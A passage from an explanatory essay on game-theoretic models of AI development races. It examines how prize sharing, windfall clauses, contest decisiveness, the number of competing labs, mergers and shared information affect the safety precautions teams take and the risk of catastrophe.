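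Sharing discoveries may improve relations, but it also helps the laggard catch up. If the leader's discoveries raised the laggard's capability from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example above, the lead would halve, and the leader's safety level would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 unless enmity also halved, from e = 1 to e = 0.5. Sharing the prize, as Bova and colleagues propose, acts like lower enmity without narrowing the lead.

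The case for sharing is stronger when the laggard gives something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Money works less well, because a laggard can take a single payment and resume the race, while a leader that pays in instalments can stop once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The bargain does not require perfect monitoring, but when the reward for winning is high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

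Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear energy in return for not seeking nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have done so. Critics argue that civilian assistance helped weapons technology to spread, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other factors, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies, also kept the number low. The treaty is encouraging evidence for such bargains, but we cannot tell from it how much sharing the technology contributed.

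A joint project goes further, because its members win or lose together. It also leaves fewer teams in the race. But it is hard to get rivals to join. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on one, and both built large nuclear arsenals.

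Common aims are easier to announce, but they may change little. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Shared standards might make the companies less suspicious of one another, but this accord leaves each of them just as eager to finish first. It also does nothing to reduce enmity between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race for superintelligence between the two countries would make cooperation on safety research much harder.

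## Winner-take-all prizes

A race can be winner-take-all in two senses. The losers may get little or nothing, or a small lead may be enough to win. These often go together, but not always. A lottery with a single jackpot is winner-take-all only in the first sense, because no player can do anything to get ahead. In a sprint final, a hundredth of a second can separate gold from silver, but the runner-up still gets a medal.

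Both senses of winner-take-all make it more tempting to cut safety. If the losers get less, a team gains more when cutting safety wins it the race. A small cut is also more likely to change the result if a small lead is more certain to win.

In the founding model, enmity sets what the losers get, but decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins, is fixed at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues use separate variables for the two, with W for the winner's advantage and σ for uncertainty about the technology. A state that races gets a boost of (1 − s)/σ over a rival that pauses, so if σ is large, cutting corners brings hardly any advantage, even when W is at its maximum.

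### Giving away part of the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. They wanted the benefits of AI to be distributed more fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the founding model to test whether it would also make the race safer.

In their version the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A firm may value the donation less than the same money in its own hands, so Bova and colleagues introduce a second number, the donation enmity e_wc. It runs from 0, where the donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. It depends partly on who chooses the causes. After a safe victory the payoffs are

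winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc)

each loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc)

The donation is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so the firms compete only for the part that the winner keeps. Enmity is the gap between the two payoffs as a share of the winner's payoff. With the clause, this effective enmity is

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × e_wc)

The clause also lowers the value of a safe outcome, multiplying it by 1 − τ × e_wc. The reduction is the same for winners and losers, so it doesn't affect how much safety teams choose. The founding model's results therefore still hold, with effective enmity in place of e. If e_wc is 0, pledging half the prize halves effective enmity. If e_wc is 1, the pledge doesn't change it, because nobody benefits from the donation.

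In the earlier example with public information, the leader has a capability of 0.8, the laggard has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If both firms pledge half the prize and e_wc is 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the leader's safety level rises from 0.20 to 0.2/0.625 = 0.32. The table also includes results for two larger pledges.

| Share pledged (τ) | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
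|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.87 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader more than triples its expected payoff by promising to give away 87% of the prize. Without the promise, it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster and getting nothing, so it does better by safely winning a small share than by taking a small chance of keeping the whole prize. Promising more than 87% lowers the leader's payoff without adding safety, because the leader already takes full precautions at 87%.

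### When firms would join

Bova and colleagues first consider an early clause, which the firms agree on before anyone knows how capable they are. If they pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero, everyone is safe, and each firm gets 1 − e_wc. They gain if this exceeds their expected payoff without a clause. With two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, each firm's expected payoff without a clause is 0.58, so they gain from the full pledge if e_wc is below about 0.4. At e = 1 and μ = 1, the race ends in disaster two times out of three and the expected payoff is 0.17. The two firms would then gain from pledging everything even to causes they consider 80% as bad as a disaster.

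Firms therefore have most to gain from a clause when the race is most dangerous, whether from high enmity, a narrow capability range or many competitors. This is encouraging, but only if firms recognise the danger. A firm that thinks its system is safe will see the clause mainly as a burden.

A firm would also like its rivals to sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues propose to prevent this with an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the others' pledges without making its own. But any one firm can block the arrangement by refusing to sign, which is a serious weakness if some competitors are foreign companies or states. Bova and colleagues leave cross-border clauses to future research.

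Firms in the model can also agree on a late clause, once they know each other's capabilities. Any late clause that benefits the leader also benefits the losers, so the leader is the one to persuade. Some clause will make the leader better off as long as e_wc is no higher than 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without a clause. When e_wc is 0.5 or less, this is true for any leader that is not already fully careful.

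### Whether firms would keep their promise

A firm that signs a clause early may regret it when it discovers that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this will rarely be a problem, because firms usually have at least as much reason to agree on a late clause as on an early one. Their formulas support only a weaker conclusion, because the leader might gladly sign some new clause and still prefer no clause to the one it already signed.

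Suppose the two firms in a race with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 have pledged the whole prize, with e_wc at 0.4. The leader gets 0.6 if it keeps the pledge. If it withdraws and the clause collapses, its expected payoff equals the safety level it would choose without a clause. It therefore gains by withdrawing whenever that level is above 0.6, as it is in 72% of races. In 56% of races, withdrawal would create no risk of disaster, because the leader is so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway. In the other 16%, withdrawal would bring back some risk, but never more than 40%.

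A bigger worry is that the winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues mention that a firm with such a windfall may have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It could also afford to spend heavily to find a loophole. The clause makes firms more careful during the race only if they expect the winner to pay afterwards. In the example with half the prize pledged, if every firm sees only an even chance of payment, effective enmity is 0.83 instead of 0.625. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.20 to just 0.24, a third of the increase when firms are certain the winner will pay.

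*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers and concentrate wealth and power in their hands. Bova and colleagues assume that everyone values the donation equally. If the winner's managers controlled the money, they might value it as much as the prize, while their rivals got nothing from it. With e = 0.5 and half the prize pledged, a loser's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the winner's would stay at 1. Effective enmity would then rise to 0.75, making the race more dangerous than without the clause. Having an independent body choose the causes would avoid this, provided all the firms trusted it.

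### Adding luck to the race

A windfall clause changes what the losers get, but the best score still wins every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this rule. In their model two states compete, with capabilities, safety levels and enmity as in the founding model. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(m × k₁)/(exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. This is a logistic contest function, and m is the race's decisiveness. Only the gap between the scores matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As m grows, luck matters less, and in the limit the best score always wins, as in the founding model.

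Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when a technology is new and researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. They expect m to be high when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because more resources then reliably lead to better results.

For states with no information, the same balance of gain and loss as in the founding model gives the equilibrium. The only difference is that a small cut in safety is less likely to change the winner, because a lucky or unlucky state may be far ahead or behind whatever its score. If luck multiplies that probability by q, a number between 0 and 1, the safety level is

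s = μ/(2eq), or 1 if that is lower

As decisiveness rises, q approaches 1. For the logistic function, q is ln(cosh(mμ/2)) divided by mμ/2, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine.

With public information the equilibrium has no general formula, though a computer can find it. If the states are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. Without luck, equally capable states would take no precautions. In the formula, halving m has the same effect as halving e, so the two senses of winner-take-all can substitute for each other.

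The next table applies these equilibrium conditions to two states at maximum enmity. The third column gives the average risk with no information and a capability range of 1. The last column gives the risk with public information for only one race, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, so comparing the two columns does not show which information condition is safer.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Risk, no information | Risk, public information, capabilities 0.8 and 0.6 |
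|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| No luck | 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Most of the increase in risk comes while the race is still fairly open. At m = 10, a state that is 0.1 ahead still loses more than a quarter of the time, yet the risk is already close to what it would be without luck. A little luck therefore makes the race only slightly safer, and the founding model's assumption that the best score always wins greatly overstates the risk only if luck plays a large part.

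### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

Luck has two opposite effects on risk. It makes states more careful, because cutting safety is less likely to win them the race. But it also lets the weaker state win more often, and under private or public information the weaker state usually takes fewer precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states have no information or only private information, greater caution always outweighs the weaker state's extra victories. More decisiveness therefore raises the risk in these cases, except where the risk is zero and stays there. In the table's third column, for example, the risk is zero until m reaches about 2.4.

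With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher in a race without luck than in a race that is almost pure luck. It need not rise steadily between those extremes. In their simulations, the risk climbs steeply at first and falls slightly once m is above about 20. The last column of the table has the same pattern. At m = 50, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.18 to be less exposed to bad luck, but the laggard, at a safety level of only 0.02, still wins 11% of the time. Without luck, the leader can take slightly more precautions and still be certain of winning. The fall in risk is too small to make a highly decisive race safe.

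States act on how decisive they believe winning the race would be, and those beliefs may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could lead states to take risks for little real advantage.

Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

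The sequence fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The United States entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised enmity at about the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent, when a close race could no longer explain them.

### Racing by choosing speed

In Gan's model, faster progress is more dangerous because it gives labs less time to learn about safety. Each of N labs devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research reduces the hazard, or the rate at which disasters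 occur, by nearly two thirds at every later level of capability.

If no lab has a disaster, each of the N labs ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The model has a separate variable for each sense of winner-take-all. The first, π = Π/(Π + NB), is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The second, κ, is how sensitive the contest is to a head start, and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan uses π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. With these values, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together, so a lead is much less decisive than in the founding model.

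A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough. Gan calls the reduction that it requires the hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%. With three equal labs, finishing a month earlier brings a lab two gains:

- The lab gets its payoff sooner, which is worth r, or 0.25% of what it expects to receive.
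- Its chance of winning the prize rises by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth one and a half times what the lab expects to receive in total, this adds 2.5%, which is κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols.

The two gains total 2.75%. The lab weighs them against the extra hazard. When only one of three labs speeds up, the total hazard rises a third as much as when all three do, so the lab keeps speeding up until the hazard added per month saved, measured as if all three had sped up together, reaches three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Multiplying each gain by N gives the two terms of the formula.

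A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, so none gains a head start. One of the labs wins the prize regardless, so the contest term disappears. The labs also have to count the whole hazard, because they all move together. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25%. Racing labs require a reduction in hazard 33 times as large before they will wait another month.

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
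|---|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The second row is therefore the starting point, and the other rows show how the risk would change from there if the contest changed.

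Halving the prize's share π also brings the risk down to 49%, because only the product of κ and π appears in the hurdle. The labs could do this by dividing half the prize equally among themselves. Sharing the prize therefore lowers the risk in Gan's model too, even though the labs choose their speed and not their precautions.

Fixing safety effort at 5% is a strong restriction. In this model a lab gets nothing from serving customers, so if it could choose, it would move the computing power it uses to serve them into safety. Gan tests the restriction by requiring all the labs to have a safety share of 25%. They respond by raising their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. At the same safety share, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

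The rule also has to bind every lab. If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. A common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year would lower the risk to 47%, even though each lab would give up far less speed than the lone lab does.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

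Racing labs go faster than the common rule allows because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm that its speed does to the others. Gan calculates how much each reason contributes to the difference between 75% and 6%.

The risk falls from 75% to 6%, or by 69 percentage points, if we remove the contest and also make each lab count all the hazard that its research adds. The contest's share of that drop depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, so it accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If the labs already count the full hazard, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

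The answer depends on the order because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Saying that the contest causes 91% of the added risk would be misleading, because removing either cause alone would eliminate more than half of it.

The contest also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% risk for racing labs instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, impatience and disregard for the other labs would be enough to push research above 50%, even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

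## More competing teams

Each new competitor lowers every other team's chance of winning. In the founding model, a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, so the expected harm shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If teams have no information and one cuts its safety level by 0.01, the added risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.005 when there are two teams, but by only 0.002 when there are five.

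The gain from cutting safety slightly does not shrink, because a small cut is as likely to overtake the best of four rivals as it is to overtake a single rival. Gain and loss balance again only when everyone is less safe, which makes winning worth less. The equilibrium safety level, μ/(en), is therefore inversely proportional to the number of teams, n.

With public information, more teams are dangerous for a different reason. The top two teams tend to be closer in capability. At μ = 1, the best team's average lead over the second best is 0.33 with two teams, 0.17 with five and 0.09 with ten. In the example race between teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a third team changes nothing if its capability is below 0.6. If its capability is between 0.6 and 1, it narrows the lead, either by coming closer to the leader than the second team was or by overtaking the leader by less than 0.2.

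### When more teams lower the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception with private information, where adding teams can lower the risk. A team of any given capability still takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals. But only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. If μ is large enough, this second effect outweighs the first.

Suppose that e = 0.5 and μ = 6. With two teams, a disaster is possible only if both capabilities are below 1.5. This happens in 6.3% of races, and a third of those end in disaster, so the risk is 2.1%. With five teams, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 3. But all five capabilities are below 3 in only 3.1% of races, and a sixth of those end in disaster, so the risk is 0.5%.

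| Teams (e = 0.5, μ = 6) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 3.8% | 33% |
| 20 | 40% | 46% | 52% |

In this example, adding teams stops reducing the risk at five teams, and a race with ten is more dangerous than a race with two. Five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8 at e = 0.5, or about 7.3 at e = 1. At those values, skill matters so much that the risk is already small. The exception also depends on secrecy, since the risk more than doubles from two teams to five when information is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see little use in splitting teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

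They also write that extra teams certainly make things worse when μ is low, but by their formula a third team slightly lowers the risk if enmity (e) is below 1/7. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk is 39.4% with two teams, 37.5% with three and 40.5% with five.

### Whether safety disappears in a large field

As the number of teams grows, the founding model's safety levels fall towards zero under all three information conditions. This result depends on assuming that capabilities have a hard upper limit and that every value below it is equally likely, so adding teams brings the strongest ones closer to the limit and to each other. The results below are based on other assumptions and do not come from the published papers on AI races.

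Suppose first that the n teams are equally capable and that luck decides between them, through the logistic contest function with decisiveness m. If they all choose a safety level s, a team that cuts its own by ε raises its chance of winning by εm(n − 1)/n². The same balance of gain and loss as in the founding model then gives

s = n/(me(n − 1)), or 1 if that is lower

At m = 5 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.40 with two teams, 0.25 with five and 0.20 with a hundred. It never falls below 1/(me), and if me is 1 or less, any number of teams will take full precautions. As more teams compete, the gain from cutting safety now shrinks along with the loss, because a team needs exceptional luck to win in a large field and a slightly better score rarely makes the difference.

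In some cases, the number of teams has no effect on safety. Suppose the teams do not know their capabilities, which follow an exponential distribution, where higher values are steadily rarer but have no upper limit. If the average capability is a, the equilibrium safety level is a/e for any number of teams. The number does not matter under public information either, because the best team's lead also averages a however many teams compete.

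*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* explains what these cases have in common. In it, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) study contests in which each player chooses how much effort to make, luck adds to or subtracts from the result, and the best performer takes the prize. Their results depend on the failure rate of the distribution of luck. This is the rate at which draws stop just above a given level, among those that have got that far. When the cost of effort rises with its square, the players' total effort equals the average failure rate at the second-highest draw. If h is that average, the safety level in the founding model with no information is

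s = 1/(e × h), or 1 if that is lower

The one difference between the two games is that effort in the tournament reduces a player's payoff even when it loses, while carelessness in the AI race reduces a team's payoff only when it wins, which is once in n races. Each team's carelessness therefore follows the same pattern as the total effort of all players in the tournament.

The next table gives the safety level at maximum enmity for five distributions, each scaled so that two teams choose 0.5. The distributions can describe either unknown capabilities or luck among equally capable teams, since both affect the score in the same way.

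| Distribution | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (founding model) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gumbel (logistic contest) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pareto (heavy tail, exponent 2) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1 |

The failure rate of the uniform and normal distributions rises without limit, so safety tends to zero as teams are added, though very slowly in the normal case. For the Gumbel distribution, the failure rate levels off. In a Pareto distribution, a few draws lie far above the rest and the failure rate falls. More teams then make the race safer, because the best team tends to be far ahead.

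It is unclear which row fits AI. Ryvkin and Drugov note that innovation often consists of many failed attempts and a rare breakthrough, which gives the value of inventions a heavy tail. If one rare insight decides who builds the technology first, a race with many teams may be no more dangerous than a race with few. If progress depends mostly on resources that several teams can buy, the leaders will probably be close together, and the founding model's conclusion applies. Ryvkin and Drugov found almost no field data on how the distribution of luck affects competitors' behaviour. Extra teams usually reduce safety, as the founding model predicts, but having many teams does not necessarily bring it close to zero.

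### Who can cause the disaster

In the models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a real race often involves several risky tests by different competitors. In the space race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. In an extension of their two-state model, the probability of avoiding a disaster is γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. Only the winner's safety level matters at γ = 1, and both levels matter equally at γ = 0.5.

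With no information, this multiplies the equilibrium safety level by

1 − e(1 − γ)

as long as the result is below 1. At maximum enmity, giving the loser equal weight therefore halves each state's precautions. In a race with μ = 1 and no luck, the risk rises from 50% to 75%. At e = 0.5 the loss of safety is only a quarter.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. Part of a state's spending on safety now helps only if its rival wins, and a hostile state cares little about that outcome. They compare it to air pollution, where governments have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulphur stays in the country that pays for it. When information is private and enmity is below its maximum, there is a second effect. Weak states become more careful because their precautions now matter even if they lose, and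 the greatest risk comes from moderately strong states, which win more often. In all three information conditions, the race is more dangerous when the loser has more effect on safety.

This extension averages the two safety levels, so it divides responsibility for a danger without increasing the danger. Alternatively, every team's system, including the losers', can cause a disaster independently. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the product of all the safety levels. A calculation that extends the founding model shows that the effect of this change depends on enmity.

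Suppose five teams with no information all take full precautions, with e = 0.5 and μ = 1. Each expects a payoff of 0.6. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 wins one percentage point more often, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. In the founding model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the cut lowers the team's expected payoff by only 0.002. The team therefore cuts safety, and in equilibrium the disaster risk is 60%. If a loser's system can also cause a disaster, the cut lowers the team's payoff by 1% in every race, or by 0.006 on average. The teams then keep full precautions, and the risk is zero.

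At e = 1, a disaster makes a losing team no worse off. The five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, as they do in the founding model, but now all five systems must work safely to avoid a disaster. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Assuming that any team's system can cause a disaster can therefore lead to a safe race when enmity is moderate and an almost certain disaster when it is extreme.

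### More laboratories, each with its own computing power

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. Each lab has its own computing power, so a new entrant doesn't reduce what the others have. In the main version, Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the labs, so an extra lab raises the risk only by making the others go faster.

| Racing labs | Hazard reduction a lab requires to wait a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
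|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

The risk increases with more labs for two reasons. As in the founding model, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. A lab that speeds up also has more rivals to take the prize from. When there are more labs, each with its own business, the prize is a smaller part of the industry's total value, but this does not fully offset the effect of the extra rivals. Adding a fifth lab leaves the risk at 81%, because labs already reach the maximum research share when there are four.

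The risk rises by 22 percentage points from two labs to three, but by only six from three to four. These increases depend on Gan's assumption that three racing labs use half their computing power for research, and on a 95% cap on that share for four labs. The direction is more reliable, because Gan proves that when the total hazard is fixed, each new lab raises the hazard reduction all labs require before they will wait.

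The proof does not apply if each lab creates its own hazard. A lab then counts all the danger of its own research, however many labs there are. In Gan's calibration, the pressure to speed up is greatest with three labs and declines from four onwards, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. By Gan's formula, five labs would require the same hazard reduction as two, about 7.5% a month, and would devote the same share of computing power to research, but they would create two and a half times as much hazard in total. Gan finds that total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, but this is a numerical result for one calibration.

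Restraint by one lab may also be less effective when there are more labs. Gan starts with a race among equal labs and calculates how the others would respond if one slowed down a little. With two labs, the rival always slows down as well. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's remaining business. This threshold rises to eight times with four labs and fifteen times with five. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up.

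### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so each firm has less when there are more firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

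Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the probability of catastrophe once someone builds it (the conditional doom risk) goes up.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit when somebody achieves AGI. Above it, a firm expects to lose on average but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the model, explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A common rule would let each company be safer without falling behind.

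Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the conditional doom risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more. A simple race that is not from the paper gives the same pattern and makes it easier to see how this can happen.

In this race, firms share a pool of resources equally and each puts a share z of its own into speed. If a firm reaches AGI first, the probability of doom is z. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. Payoffs are worth less the later they come. Before anyone knows who will win, each of n firms values the arrival of AGI at

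(1 − z)/n − z

The first part is the firm's chance of a safe victory, and the second is its loss from doom, which does not depend on who wins. With more firms, only the first part shrinks, so the total eventually becomes negative.

The table shows the equilibrium for a pool large enough that, with two firms, a payoff on the day AGI arrives is worth half as much today.

| Firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Doom risk | Doom risk if every firm's resources double |
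|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 26.6% | 27.2% |

A firm chooses its speed by comparing what it gets by finishing now with what it can expect if the race continues. More resources bring the finish closer, which gives the expected value of continuing more weight in that choice. With two firms, this value is positive, so more resources make staying in the race more valuable and give the firm less reason to rush. With three firms, the value is zero, and bringing the finish closer changes nothing. With five firms, the value is negative, so more resources make continuing worse, and the firm puts more into speed because only winning could still benefit it.

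The changes in this example are small, and only their direction is meaningful. Still, the example is a reason for caution about policies that limit every firm's access to computing power. Such limits could delay AGI, and could make it safer if many firms are competing but more dangerous if few are. Dziuda recommends considering policies that limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining firms, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

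Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about what a single firm can do. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, and all the firms may end up better off.

### Merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But their comparison of, for example, five teams with four assumes that a merged team's capability is drawn at random from the same range as any other team's. Real teams that merged would combine their staff, money and ideas, and the result would depend on which teams merged.

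Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with public information and maximum enmity. The leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the first two merge and keep a capability of 0.8, their lead over the third is 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. They also have a reason to merge, since their expected payoff is 0.5 together but 0.2 and zero apart. But if the second and third merge and reach 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A merger between trailing teams can therefore make the race more dangerous, even though it removes a competitor.

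In the founding model, merging all the teams into one would bring complete safety, because a lone team has nobody to beat and loses everything in a disaster. The assumption that it loses everything is unrealistic. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release an AI system that may prove unsafe, starting with a monopolist that pays for only part of the harm. The monopolist chooses the right time for society only if the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of consumer benefit to its profit. If an accident would do 100 in harm to society and the firm would pay 20, the unpaid harm is four times what the firm pays. Its timing would be right only if consumers also gained four times as much as the firm. If they gained less, the monopolist could release the system too early even without competitors.

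Competition can also cause delay in this model. If a release would reveal whether the technology is safe, each of two firms may wait for the other to take the risk. A merged firm would sometimes release sooner. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so this result is less relevant to an irreversible catastrophe. A premature race is more likely in their model when the firms' technologies are similar, because both are then more likely to turn out safe, and a firm that waited would lose customers to its rival.

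Mergers also have drawbacks that the race models leave out. Competition usually lowers prices and gives customers more choice, and Gan warns that a model with no prices or demand cannot show what consumers would gain or lose. Even agreements short of a merger are controversial. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Gan distinguishes standards for safety or the pace of research, which might deserve different treatment, from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

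The reduction in risk may not be worth those drawbacks if a more effective measure is available. In Gan's calibration, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. A merger removes the need to monitor the partners' promises to each other, but the remaining labs still race.

Adding a team could sometimes make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome, because the project might succeed and because private firms become more cautious in response. According to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious when it falls behind, which is when a government would be under the most pressure to turn it into another competitor.

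## What teams know about each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's capabilities or their own. They find this surprising, and write that "we'd be better off not knowing". They call it an information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information that can do harm when it spreads.

### Why ignorance can make a race safer

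Suppose two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% in every race. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The lead is greater than 0.5 in only a quarter of races, so knowing the capabilities makes those races safer and the rest more dangerous. The average risk rises to 67%.

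Teams that don't know each other's capabilities are cautious about cutting safety because they can't tell when a cut would win them the race. Giving up 0.1 of safety raises a team's chance of winning by only about ten percentage points, and it adds danger to every race the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is 0.1 behind can see that cutting safety by slightly more than 0.1 would put it in front. The leader then has to give up safety to stay ahead.

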